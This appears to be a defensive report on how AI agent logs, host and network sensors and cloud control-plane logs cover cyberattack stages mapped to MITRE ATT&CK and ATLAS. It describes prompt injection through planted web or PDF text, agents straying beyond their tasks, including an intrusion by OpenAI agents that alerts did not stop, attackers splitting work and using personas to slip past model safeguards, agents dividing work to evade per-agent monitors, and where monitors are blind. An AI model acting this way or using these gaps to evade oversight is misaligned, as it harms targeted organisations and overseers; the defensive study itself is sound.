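# What AI agent monitors can see of a cyberattack, and what needs host and network controls

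## Intrusion stages and the records each kind of monitor keeps

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or another program's interface. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, can keep an agent log of the instructions the agent received, its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. An agent monitor is a person or program that reads this log and raises alerts or blocks actions. Operators use monitors to catch, among other things, an agent that has started to attack computer systems, whether it strayed beyond its task or an outsider redirected it.

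Three older kinds of computer security monitor serve the same purpose. A host sensor is software on a machine that records processes, file access and privilege changes. A network sensor records connections, traffic volumes and name lookups (the queries that turn a web address into a numerical one). A control-plane log, kept by cloud services and by systems that manage user identities or clusters of machines, records who requested which change or credential. All three record an attack's effects, which look much the same whether a person or an AI produced them.

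None of the four records covers a whole intrusion. How much each one covers depends on what the attacker is doing and who runs the agent.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security teams usually describe attacks using terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum et al., 2018) traces the catalogue to exercises on MITRE's own network, where one team played the intruder, another tried to detect it, and both needed the same words for what had happened. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Version 20, introduced in MITRE's October *Updates* (2026), has 227 techniques under 15 tactics for company networks and cloud systems.

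A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given moment, and a technique is a way of achieving it. For example, an attacker whose tactic is stealing passwords might use the technique of copying them from a file where somebody left them. The catalogue draws mainly on published incident reports, so it probably lacks methods that nobody has reported yet. MITRE currently lists the following tactics.

| Tactic | What the attacker does |
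|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker gathers information for planning the attack. |
| Resource Development | The attacker acquires what the attack will need, such as servers, accounts and tools. |
| Initial Access | The attacker gets into the target's network. |
| Execution | The attacker runs malicious code. |
| Persistence | The attacker secures the foothold so as not to lose it. |
| Privilege Escalation | The attacker gains higher-level permissions. |
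| Stealth | The attacker hides, or makes the activity look normal. |
| Defense Impairment | The attacker breaks security tools so that defenders cannot see, or cannot trust, what is going on. |
| Credential Access | The attacker steals account names and passwords. |
| Discovery | The attacker works out what the environment contains. |
| Lateral Movement | The attacker moves on to other systems inside the environment. |
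| Collection | The attacker gathers the data worth taking. |
| Command and Control | The attacker communicates with the compromised systems to steer them. |
| Exfiltration | The attacker takes the data out. |
| Impact | The attacker manipulates, interrupts or destroys systems and data. |

The rows are in this order for convenience. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* call the tactics "unordered" and say that a single intrusion may not include them all, whereas the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has fixed phases. Intruders repeat stages. Someone who lands on one machine looks around, finds a password, moves to a second machine and looks around again, and may go through discovery, credential access and lateral movement a dozen times in an afternoon. Intruders also skip stages. Someone who logs in with a bought password may never need to run malicious code,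 and a thief who wants a single database has little reason to secure a foothold after copying it.

Sources from before April 2026 list 14 tactics for company networks because they predate MITRE's *Updates* (2026), which split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The split is useful for thinking about monitors because an attacker who imitates normal traffic leaves records that look innocent, while one who switches off logging leaves a gap in the records.

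### The agent cycle and where a monitor can read it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows. Most agents use some variation of it. The agent software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software carries out any requested call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

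Codex sends the accumulated history with every request, so the provider (the company that serves the model) receives something close to a full agent log while the work is still going on. The provider can also see more of the reasoning than the user's machine can. In Bolin's example, the user's machine receives a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps the decryption key but none of the data, so a monitor at the provider can read the traffic only as it passes. Once the history exceeds a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the latest request no longer contains the early steps word for word.

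The operator can read the same cycle on its own machines. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that collects the files three coding agents (Cursor, Cline and Claude Code) leave on employees' computers. From these files it rebuilds each session, including the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results, and it adds a list of the software packages on the machine. An operator that is also its own provider can have everything in one place. IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that, in standard deployments, OpenAI's monitor for its staff's coding agents reads the whole conversation, including the model's chain of thought.

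Operators who rely on the agent software's export function may get much less. Elastic, which sells log-search and security software, lists five kinds of event that Claude Code exports: the user's prompt, the decision to permit a tool call, the tool result, the request to the model, and any error from that request. Elastic describes the tool-result event as just the tool's name, the call's duration and whether it succeeded. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, documents a fuller trace that links each prompt to the calls it triggered. That trace is off by default, and even when it is on, it omits prompt text, tool inputs and tool content until an administrator enables each of them separately. With all of these enabled, the trace still marks a failed call as failed without recording its output text. This matters for security because an agent that attempts access it should not have will produce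 many failed calls.

The draft industry format, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, also allows agent logs that contain no content. It requires a record to name the operation (such as invoking an agent or executing a tool) and the provider, but makes the system instructions and chat history optional.

Some operators instead put a gateway between the agent and its tools or its model to read the traffic there. Li and colleagues decided against this. They concede that a gateway is easier to build, but it would have required changes to the agent programs and would have captured the calls without their context. But a gateway's record does not depend on the agent's own account, as Brömme (2026) notes in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*. Suppose an agent reports that a privileged call failed, while the gateway has a record of sending the call and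 the outside system has a receipt for it. An operator with only the agent's report would believe that the call had failed.

### What each record contains and lacks

Only the agent log records the reason for an action. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sensor that tracks only system activity cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing malicious code. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of commercial host sensors, which record that a process wrote a file but not the prompt that led to it.

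The agent log, however, covers only what passes through the agent software. One tool call can start a script that does a hundred things, but the log records only the command and whatever text the script printed. Work that runs later doesn't appear at all. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that an attacker has persuaded to install a scheduled job. The agent log records the installation. An hour later, when the agent may have already exited, the operating system's scheduler starts the job, which opens a connection to the attacker. The agent log records neither event. A host sensor can record both, but its record of them begins with the scheduler and shows no link to a conversation with an AI.

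Both research groups tried to join the two records on a single machine. Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight reads the agent's traffic with the model before encryption and records system activity. It links the two by process ancestry, by timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response) and by matching words such as file names. In one trial, an agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model used those to classify the behaviour as inconsistent with the agent's task. This method misses the scheduled job because the job has a different ancestor and runs far outside the time window. Bao and colleagues' tool labels each file the agent writes, and the label passes to any process that later opens the file. The tool traced the scheduled job to the conversation it came from and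 slowed ordinary work by at most 8%. The evidence so far is two case studies, and nobody has measured how often the labels spread too far or go missing.

Host sensors are needed to find unregistered agents, because an operator cannot check the log of an agent it does not know about. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a Windows detector for AI agents that employees run without their company's approval. It looks for signs of them in running processes, open connections, recent name lookups, system settings and files. Each sign is weak by itself, so the detector combines them.

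A network sensor records even less about why something was done. It can record which address a machine contacted, when, and how much data it transferred, but it can read the content only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator has arranged to decrypt it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes in its summary of the command-and-control tactic that attackers commonly imitate expected traffic. Their traffic is especially hard to detect when it is encrypted and goes to a service the company permits, because then neither the destination nor the content stands out.

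*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tested its own system, AEGIS, and four simpler defences on recorded traces of four attacks by agents on high-performance computers. A network tool that looks for leaking data caught two. An audit of file access also caught two, but missed violations that happened only on the network. A tool that analysed each agent separately caught none, because the agents had divided the work and each one looked plausible alone. AEGIS, which correlates activity across agents, caught all four. The test used only four traces and was run by AEGIS's designers, so the scores are weak evidence about detection rates in general, but the reasons for the misses are believable.

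The control-plane log differs most from the others because it is kept by the service that receives a request, not the machine that sends it. Entries typically contain the account, the operation, the time and the caller's network address. Of the record types MITRE uses in its detection advice, account authentication and cloud service listing come from control-plane logs, while process creation and file access come from host sensors. A control-plane log identifies the credential used, but it cannot show whether the person or program using it was entitled to it, or what happens inside a machine.

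### One stolen credential in four records

Suppose a company asks its coding agent to repair a failing deployment script. The agent opens a configuration file where a developer once left a key to the company's cloud account. Twenty minutes later, a machine elsewhere logs in to the account with that key.

| Record | The agent reads the key | A second machine uses the key |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The request to repair the script, the agent's reasoning, the tool call that opened the file and, if the operator keeps tool results, the key itself | Nothing |
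| Host sensor | The process that opened the file, its user account and the time | Nothing on the agent's machine; perhaps something on the second machine, if its owner runs a sensor |
| Network sensor | Nothing for the reading itself, then an encrypted connection to the model provider | A connection to the cloud service, if it crosses a network that the company watches |
| Control-plane log | Nothing, because opening a local file involves no cloud service | The account, the operation, the time and the caller's address |

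The agent log ends at the tool result. If the agent itself had made the login through a tool call, the log would also contain the command and the reply. But once someone else has the key, the log doesn't record what they do.

It is harder to tell how the key got out than it seems, because a Codex-type agent returns every tool result to the provider with its next request. Even a well-behaved agent that reads the file therefore sends the key outside the network, over a connection that looks no different from a malicious one. Li and colleagues' system at Uber found hundreds of credentials that had inadvertently left the company's network. If the agent log stores tool results in full, someone could also steal the key from there.

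To connect the two columns, an analyst has to match the key in the file to the account in the control-plane log. The login alone will seldom prompt anybody to try. Strom and colleagues use this technique (Valid Accounts, T1078 in ATT&CK) as an example of something a defender should record but rarely raise an alert about without further context, because people log in to accounts all day. Here the context would be an unfamiliar address and an agent that had opened the key file twenty minutes earlier, which are in different records. MITRE's entry on a September 2025 espionage campaign describes the same sequence. Attackers used Claude Code to extract authentication certificates from configuration files (Credentials In Files, T1552.001), then used harvested credentials to get into databases and other internal systems.

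### Detecting and preventing

A rule that refuses the key from any address outside the company's network would have stopped the second machine without anyone reading a log. Such a rule is a preventive control, which stops an action, whereas detection reports one. An agent monitor can do either, depending on where it sits. Uber's collector runs once an hour, so it can only report what has already happened. Li and colleagues added separate hooks inside the agent software that block a serious credential leak in real time. Brömme's design separates detection from prevention more fully. Its detection layer issues findings, and a different layer with its own authorisation decides whether to act on them, so a mistaken or manipulated detector cannot shut things down by itself.

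Preventive controls also have gaps. The sandbox that Codex describes to its model restricts file and network access for Codex's own shell tool. Bolin notes that tools the user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits. In *Attestation is All You Need*, strict sandboxing was one of the defences, and it blocked the two of the four attacks that crossed a hard boundary.

Unlike enforcing a firewall rule, detecting an attack requires deciding what a missing log entry means. Brömme proposes that an expected event with no matching record should count as "unobserved" only if the recording path was working at the time, and as "unknown" otherwise. Neither label proves that the event did not happen. The proposal is an untested conceptual draft, but the distinction is sound, and it applies directly to an agent log whose operator never turned on recording of tool results.

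### Who runs the agent, and who holds its log

In the cloud-key example, the company under attack also ran the agent. Often someone else runs it, and then who has the agent log matters more than what it contains. Four arrangements cover most cases.

In one case, the operator's own agent exceeds its task. The operator holds the agent log, and the provider may hold a copy. If the agent damages the operator's own systems, the operator is also the target (the organisation whose systems are attacked) and can read all the records. If the agent breaks into another organisation's systems, as in the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the target has to ask the operator for the log and may not know that an AI was involved until it does.

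An outsider can also hijack the operator's agent, typically by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, a method known as prompt injection. The operator still holds the log and is usually also the target. This is close to the best case for an agent monitor, because the log contains the planted text as a tool result, followed by the point where the agent departs from its task. But if the monitor is a language model, it reads the planted text too, and Brömme warns that an attacker can use this legitimate channel to send instructions to the monitor.

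When an attacker runs an agent on a provider's model, the attacker is the operator and keeps the log on its own machines. The provider receives the requests, and the target can read neither the log nor the requests. The September 2025 campaign, which MITRE says reached about 30 organisations, worked this way. The provider could not see it clearly because the attackers broke the work into discrete tasks and used invented personas to get past the model's safeguards. The provider is still a natural place to look. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how far public information can reveal AI agents that have escaped control, observes that any agent relying on a frontier model must send its reasoning through a small number of cloud providers.

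An attacker who runs a model on its own machines avoids that bottleneck. Only the attacker holds the agent log, and the target has no provider to ask for help. The attacker can also use the same agent software. Bolin mentions that a user can point Codex at any server that offers the same interface as OpenAI's, so recognising the program does not show who serves the model. *Signals in the Noise* finds just two kinds of public trace for fully self-hosted agents, and both depend on particular uses, mainly contributions to public code. The target has to work from its own host sensors, network sensors and control-plane logs, which record the attacker's activity only once it reaches the target's systems.

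## Coverage worked out on paper from ATT&CK

A security team can estimate in advance what its monitors would record of an attack. It takes a list of techniques from ATT&CK, works out what data each would leave behind, and checks which of its records contain that data. The team's coverage is the share of techniques with a usable record.

### The method

1. The team chooses the techniques. It might take the whole catalogue, or just the techniques that one group of attackers has used.
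2. For each technique, it lists the data that would show it. For Credentials In Files, that is mainly a record of which process opened which file.
3. It finds the layer that produces the data. Host sensors record file access. An agent log does too, as long as the agent opened the file through a tool call.
4. It marks the cell where the technique and the layer meet.
5. It counts the marks in each column.

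The list of attacks chosen in the first step determines much of the result. A list made up mostly of attacks on Windows machines favours host sensors, and a list of attacks on cloud accounts favours control-plane logs, so a coverage figure means little without the list used to calculate it.

The figure also depends on the version of ATT&CK. MITRE released version 20 on 13 October 2026 and has since issued a minor update, 20.1. When version 19 split Defense Evasion in April, Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explained how customers could find and relabel the detection rules they had written themselves. A team that skipped this could appear to have lost coverage even though its rules still caught the same activity.

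ATT&CK supplies much of the second step. Since version 18, released in October 2025, it has described detection through strategies and analytics. A detection strategy is an approach to detecting one technique. It contains one or more analytics, which describe what to look for on a particular platform such as Windows or Linux. Analytics use data components, types of record such as Process Creation or File Access. MITRE now counts 703 strategies, 1,770 analytics and 106 data components for company networks and cloud systems.

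The number of detection strategies in ATT&CK doesn't measure coverage, because MITRE seems to write one for every entry, whether or not a defender has much chance of observing it. Version 18 had 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques (narrower variants), 691 in all, and MITRE published exactly 691 strategies with it. In version 19 both totals were 697. One entry, Query Public AI Services, covers attackers who ask a chatbot for help in choosing and researching targets. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) warns in its only analytic that much of this activity is invisible to the target, and suggests looking for later stages instead.

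For the third step, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has published mappings from ATT&CK to real tools. Its *Overview* explains that a defender can start from a worrying technique and find a tool that might detect it, or ask how buying another tool would change coverage. The Center's *Sensor Mappings To ATT&CK* covers six sources of data. Four of them (Auditd, OSQuery, Sysmon and the Windows event log) record activity on a machine, Zeek records network traffic, and CloudTrail is Amazon's log of requests to its cloud services. The Center built the mappings on ATT&CK version 13.1, using a layer of "data sources" that MITRE has since retired, so using them with the current version takes some translation.

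None of the six is an agent log, and ATT&CK has no data component for one. The list MITRE published with version 18 has 106 components, none of them specific to an AI agent's prompts, reasoning or tool calls, and the total hasn't changed since. The nearest is Application Log Content, which could hold almost anything a program writes about itself. Anyone who wants a column for the agent log has to use their own judgement to fill it in.

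### Fifteen tactics against four records

The following table fills in all four columns for a case that favours the defender. A company's own agent attacks the company, because it strayed from its task or an outsider hijacked it. The company keeps full agent logs, including tool results. It also has sensors on its machines and at the main junctions of its network, but it does not decrypt traffic.

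"Most" means the record would contain the act for most of the tactic's techniques. "Some" means it would contain the act for a minority of them, or only under certain conditions, and "none" means it would for hardly any. The marks are illustrative judgements, and a team with different systems would change several of them.

| Tactic | Agent log | Host sensor | Network sensor | Control-plane log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
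| Reconnaissance | Most: searches and page visits are tool calls | Some: the process that searches, not the question it asks | Some: scans and visits to outside sites, not their content | None: public sources need no company login |
| Resource Development | Some: what the agent builds or signs up for, not what somebody bought earlier | Some: tools that the agent builds on a company machine | None: an encrypted visit to a hosting firm does not reveal a purchase | None: outside accounts appear in other firms' logs |
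| Initial Access | Some: planted text in a tool result, not an outsider's own login | Some: odd processes from an exploited program, not logins to cloud services | Some: connections into the company's network, not those straight to the cloud | Some: logins to central accounts, not exploited software |
| Execution | Some: the command and its printed output, not what a script then starts | Most: each process, its parent and its user | None: code running on one machine need not send anything | Some: new containers and cloud functions, not ordinary programs |
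| Persistence | Some: jobs that the agent installs by direct command, not those a script installs | Most: new scheduled jobs, services and start-up entries | None: the installation is local | Some: new accounts and keys, not local jobs |
| Privilege Escalation | Some: direct commands, not a change inside a running script | Most: changes of user or privilege on the machine | None: a local exploit needs no connection | Some: new roles and permissions, not local exploits |
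| Stealth | Some: stated plans to hide and direct commands, not disguises inside a script | Most: renamed programs and deleted traces, however normal they look | Some: disguised traffic, not disguised files | Some: use of borrowed accounts, not disguised files |
| Defense Impairment | Most: the command that disables a tool, if the agent cannot alter its own log | Some: the moment a tool stops, then a gap | Some: a sensor's reports stop arriving, with no reason given | Some: disabled cloud logging and changed firewall rules, not local tools |
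| Credential Access | Most: the file that the agent opened and the secret in it | Most: access to key files, password stores and memory | Some: password guessing across the network, not local files | Some: failed logins and requests to a secrets store, not local files |
| Discovery | Most: the commands and the answers | Most: the processes that list files, users and settings | Some: scans of other machines, not a look around one machine | Some: requests that list accounts and cloud resources |
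| Lateral Movement | Some: the outgoing command, not everything that runs on the next machine | Most: the login and the first processes, if the next machine has a sensor | Most: connections between machines, if they cross a watched junction | Some: logins through the central identity service, not with a local key |
| Collection | Some: the agent's own reads, not a script that gathers files in bulk | Some: file reads and new archives, not queries to outside services | Some: bulk copies between machines, not local reads | Some: reads of cloud storage, if the service logs them |
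| Command and Control | Some: instructions that the agent itself fetches, not another program's channel | Some: the process behind the channel, not the messages | Most: destinations, timing and volume | None: the channel needs no company login |
| Exfiltration | Some: uploads by tool call, not by a script or a later job | Some: the process and the files it opened, not the amount it sent | Most: destination and volume | Some: copies to another cloud account, not uploads from a machine |
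| Impact | Some: the destructive command, not delayed effects | Most: deleted or encrypted files and stopped services | Some: floods of traffic, not deleted files | Some: deleted cloud machines, backups and accounts |

Host sensors have "most" in eight rows, the agent log in four, network sensors in three and control-plane logs in none. At least one of the four records has "most" in 12 of the 15 rows. The exceptions are Resource Development, Initial Access and Collection, whose techniques are too varied for any single record to cover most of them. Without the agent log, the total falls from 12 to 10, because only the agent log has "most" for Reconnaissance and Defense Impairment.

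The zero for control-plane logs partly results from grading whole tactics. For a company that does everything in the cloud, the grades in that column would be higher in nearly every row. And in the stolen-key example, the control-plane log was the only one sure to record the second machine's login.

In the agent log's column, most of the partial marks are for work that carries on after the tool call returns. An agent that ran a separate command for each step of an attack would fill almost the whole column. One that wrote a long script and ran it once would leave the script in the log, and a careful reader could work out what it was meant to do. But the log would not show which parts of the script ran or what they found.

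### Ten techniques under four arrangements

The table assumes that the defender can read the agent log. An illustrative intrusion using ten ATT&CK techniques shows how much depends on that assumption. A scheduled job installed earlier carries out the last two techniques. Another ten techniques would give different totals. "Yes" means that somebody other than the attacker holds an agent log that records the act.

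| Technique | The company's own agent strays | An outsider hijacks the company's agent | The attacker uses a provider's model | The attacker runs its own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query Public AI Services: asks a chatbot about the company's staff | Yes | No, the outsider did this beforehand | Yes | No |
| Acquire Infrastructure: rents a server | Yes | No, the outsider did this beforehand | No, the attacker does this by hand | No |
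| Valid Accounts: logs in with a working password | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Command and Scripting Interpreter: runs commands | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheduled Task/Job: installs a job to run later | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credentials In Files: reads a key from a file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network Service Discovery: scans for other machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remote Services: logs in to a second machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
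| Application Layer Protocol: the job exchanges messages with the rented server | No | No | No | No |
| Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol: the job sends data out | No | No | No | No |
| **Total in a log that somebody other than the attacker holds** | **8** | **6** | **7** | **0** |
| **Total in a log that the target holds** | **8** | **6** | **0** | **0** |

The hijacked agent's log covers less than the straying agent's because the outsider prepared the attack elsewhere. In the third arrangement, the provider's log covers seven techniques and the target's covers none. A provider's log can in principle cover any stage of an attack, because the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity had used its models for all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. But the provider may hold the record and still not recognise the attack, as in the September 2025 campaign.

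The fourth column is zero because the attacker holds the only log. An attacker with its own model does not need the first technique, since it can ask that model the same questions. If it asks a public chatbot instead, the chatbot's provider has a record of the questions.

The last eight techniques all touch the company's systems, so its host sensors, network sensors and control-plane logs could cover all eight in every column, whoever runs the agent. If the straying agent attacked somebody else's company, the eight techniques in the first column would appear in the operator's log but not the target's.

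### What ATLAS adds for attacks on AI systems

MITRE has a second catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), for attacks on AI systems. Its July 2026 version has 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to a tactic in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, in which the attacker gains some way to use or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, in which the attacker prepares an attack on the model, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on. ATLAS still has Defense Evasion as a single tactic and has no counterpart to Defense Impairment.

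In 2025, Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, contributed the catalogue's first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at agents. The additions MITRE listed that October include taking credentials from an agent's configuration, finding out what tools an agent has, and sending data out through an agent's tool calls.

For some of these attacks, the agent log is by far the best record. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* describes attackers who use a company's own AI services to collect sensitive information. An agent may have access to data that its users cannot reach directly, so an attacker with an ordinary account can ask the agent for it. A host sensor would record the agent querying a database, which is its job, while the agent log would record who asked for what. ATLAS, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB, recommends logging requests to AI services to detect malicious queries.

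Other attacks bypass the agent log. MITRE's *AI Service API* describes a technique in which the attacker hides commands to a compromised machine in the normal traffic of an AI service. A network sensor would record a connection to a service the company permits. If malware makes the connection, the company's agent log has no record of it. A host sensor might show an unfamiliar process contacting the service, and the service's provider would have the messages.

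Some techniques in ATLAS leave nothing in any of the four records, although a defender could still find them. *MITRE ATLAS for AI Agent Attack Detection* (Hirschberg, 2026) sorts the catalogue's techniques by the kind of evidence they leave. Roughly 60 to 70% of those relevant to agents produce a signal while the agent runs. Others show up only in settings, such as an account with more permissions than it needs, which a scan of the settings can find. Others arise before the agent runs, such as poisoned training data, which checks on where the data came from may find. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells monitoring for running cloud systems, so the share deserves some caution, but the distinction is useful.

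Both catalogues also have gaps in how they cover agents. Hirschberg points out that none of the techniques Zenity contributed is specific to coordination between agents, such as one agent delegating work to another or several sharing a memory. In the attack in *Attestation is All You Need*, for example, agents divided the work so that each agent's part looked plausible on its own. An analyst could label each agent's actions with existing techniques, but the labels would leave out the coordination that made the actions an attack.

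Another gap arises because ATT&CK and ATLAS both assume an adversary. MITRE defines every ATT&CK tactic by what "the adversary is trying" to do, but when an agent strays from its task on its own, there is no adversary in that sense. A team can treat the agent as the adversary and label its actions accordingly. However, neither framework has a tactic for the point where the agent departs from its task, which is what an agent log is best suited to show.

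The boundary between the catalogues is shifting. MITRE says version 20 of ATT&CK adds AI-focused techniques, and Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists AI prompt injection as one of the nine additions.

### Structural zeros

Expel, a company that watches its customers' systems for attacks, maps its detections to ATLAS. Crone (2026), in *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS*, reports that the detections cover 13 of the 16 tactics and calls the other three (Reconnaissance, Resource Development and AI Attack Staging) "structural zeros". According to Crone, attackers do all of this work outside the target's environment, so a team that monitors only that environment could not detect it.

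MITRE's *PRE Matrix* lists 12 techniques under Reconnaissance and 9 under Resource Development, and places all of them outside the victim's environment. Those 21 make up about 9% of ATT&CK's techniques, so a coverage target that includes the whole catalogue is too broad.

AI Attack Staging fits the label less well. MITRE includes poisoning the target's model in its definition and says that *some* of the tactic's techniques can happen offline, which implies that others do not. An attacker who tampers with a model on the company's servers touches systems the company can watch. Resource Development is also partly visible. MITRE notes that attackers who download a company's published models or data sets may do so from servers the company controls, which gives the company some information about who took them.

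These zeros also apply only to what the target can see. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) gives two examples. Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to North Korea, used language models to identify think tanks to target, and APT42, linked to Iran, used them to look for official email addresses. The targets could not see this, but whoever served the models received every question. When a company's own agent does the reconnaissance, the company's agent log contains it, which is why that cell says "most" in the main table.

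Another weakness of Expel's figure as a measure of coverage is that it counts tactics. A company could count a tactic as covered with a single detection, even if the tactic includes many techniques.

### Whether the early stages of an agent attack leave a signal

Some vendors go further and say that the early stages of an attack on an agent cannot be detected even inside the target's environment. *The AI Agent Attack Kill Chain* (Rozen, 2026) divides such an attack into seven stages and calls the first three silent: reconnaissance, the agent's intake of a poisoned document, and the hijacking of its intent. Rozen argues that nothing has executed during these stages, so there is no system call, network connection or API call to inspect. Rozen therefore recommends that defenders catch the attack at the first stage that executes something, and then work backwards.

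This is mostly right for host sensors, because a program that records processes can't distinguish a malicious sentence in a document from any other text. It's much less convincing where the operator logs instructions, tool results and reasoning. An agent usually reads a document through a tool call, and the result, including any planted text, goes into the log before the agent acts on it. If the agent then explains in its reasoning why it is changing course, the log also contains evidence of the hijacking.

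In Crone's example, an employee uploads a vendor's PDF to an AI assistant that has access to internal systems. The PDF contains an instruction, hidden in tiny white text, to search for credentials and summarise them. The detection looks for instruction-like text that the user never typed, followed by a tool call unrelated to the user's request. The instruction-like text is present before the assistant has done anything harmful.

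Rozen is chief executive of ARMO, Hirschberg's company. Rozen calls the prompt injection stage silent, but Hirschberg had listed a runtime signal for it thirteen days before Rozen's article appeared: instruction-like text from an untrusted source entering the agent's context.

Rozen's own remedy also depends on records of the early stages. In the article, an analyst starts from a visible event and traces it back to a tool call, then to the document that carried the instruction, and then to when the system indexed that document days earlier. This works only if something recorded the document and the indexing. "Silent" therefore has to mean that these stages raised no alarm at the time, which is a much weaker claim than saying they left no trace.

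The claim is partly right. If an attacker plants text in a company wiki, the agent log contains no trace of it until an agent retrieves the page, which could take weeks. The wiki's edit history may show who planted it. An attacker who probes a company's chatbot leaves prompts in the log, but these may look like ordinary questions. A hijacked agent may also act without explaining itself, or the operator may receive only a summary of its reasoning. Rozen's description fits well for the many operators who don't log content at all.

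### What a filled cell means, and what the table predicts

A filled cell means only that the data exist. Nobody may be looking at them, the rules may not pick the attack out from ordinary activity, or the alert may come too late. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* says that sensor events cannot always perfectly detect the behaviours they map to, because a sensor records small events while ATT&CK describes whole actions.

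The Center's *Blog Posts* introduce two case studies of this problem on Windows. One examined 144 detection rules and concluded that mapping rules to ATT&CK does not reveal how deep or good the detection is. The other used the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, to show that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in how rules handle the different ways of carrying out each one. For example, a rule that detects one way of stealing passwords from memory fills the same cell in the ATT&CK matrix as a rule that detects ten ways.

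A team has to carry out a technique to learn whether its filled cell leads to an alert. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has started to script attacks on AI systems for this purpose, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots.

The table does make predictions, and experiments and incident records can show them to be wrong.

1. When an operator's own agent attacks and the operator logs content, the agent log will contain evidence of the attack before host or network sensors do. A case where the full log looks innocent until a host sensor shows damage would count against this.
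2. A monitor that reads only the agent log will do best on discovery and credential access. It will do worst once a script, a scheduled job or a second machine takes over, which affects persistence, command and control, and exfiltration most. If such monitors do equally well at every stage, the agent log's column is too pessimistic.
3. When an attacker runs the agent, the target will detect the intrusion from its host sensors, network sensors or control-plane logs. An agent log will help only if the attacker leaves a copy behind or a provider shares one.
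4. Targets will rarely detect an outside attacker's reconnaissance or resource development, but providers sometimes will.
5. When a thief uses a stolen cloud key from a machine outside the company, the company's evidence of that use will come from the control-plane log.

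## Detection engineering: from a mapped technique to an alert that is acted on

Detection engineering is the work of building and maintaining the rules that turn a record into an alert. Coverage figures often count a technique as soon as one rule carries its label, but a lot can still go wrong between that label and an alert that someone acts on. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found that two products can both cover a technique without covering the same real-world threats.

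### The life of a detection rule

An intruder may try to hide by clearing a machine's event logs. A team trying to catch this on its Windows machines starts with a hypothesis, for example that the intruder will use Windows' built-in log-management tool. A rule that detects this method is enough for the team to count the technique (Indicator Removal, T1070) as covered, even though there are other ways to clear a log.

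Next, the team's host sensors have to record each new process and the command that started it, and send that record to the system that runs the rules. If a machine has no sensor, or a software update renames the field that holds the command, the rule never matches on that machine, and usually nobody gets an error message.

Someone then writes a rule to detect the technique. Virkud and colleagues reproduce one from Carbon Black, a commercial host sensor. The rule matches any process with the Windows tool's name and a command to clear a log, unless the command contains either of two strings common in legitimate administration.

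To test the rule, the team clears a log on a spare machine and waits for the alert. A pass shows only that this way of clearing a log raises an alert on this machine today. In a larger exercise, a red team (people the organisation has asked to attack it) carries out a whole intrusion, which also tests whether anyone reacts. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that CISA's two recent exercises had very different results.

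Once the rule runs on real machines, it will also match harmless activity, so the team has to tune it, for example by excluding strings, as Carbon Black's rule does with two. Each exclusion also lets through any attack that matches it. Coding agents make tuning harder because they run commands and read configuration files all day. Capstone Technologies Group's *Enterprise AI Adoption Reshapes SOC Detection for Claude, Codex and Cursor* reports that the security company Intezer classed 94.1% of alerts about them as noise. If the team responds by exempting approved agents from its host rules, those rules won't catch an outsider who hijacks one of those agents.

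When a rule raises an alert about a cleared log on one machine, an analyst has to find out whether an administrator had a good reason to clear it. This takes time, and if the rule has a low severity score, the alert may wait until the next day. Even after the analyst correctly identifies an attack, it can continue until someone with the authority to disconnect the machine does so. In the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, alerts did not stop OpenAI's agents.

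### What detection products cover

In October 2022, Virkud and colleagues copied the rules of three commercial products and compared the rules' labels with the 191 techniques in ATT&CK version 11. Coverage here means the share of those techniques with at least one rule.

| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques with a rule | Coverage | Coverage by high-rated rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (rated by severity) |
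| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (rated by risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (rated by risk) |

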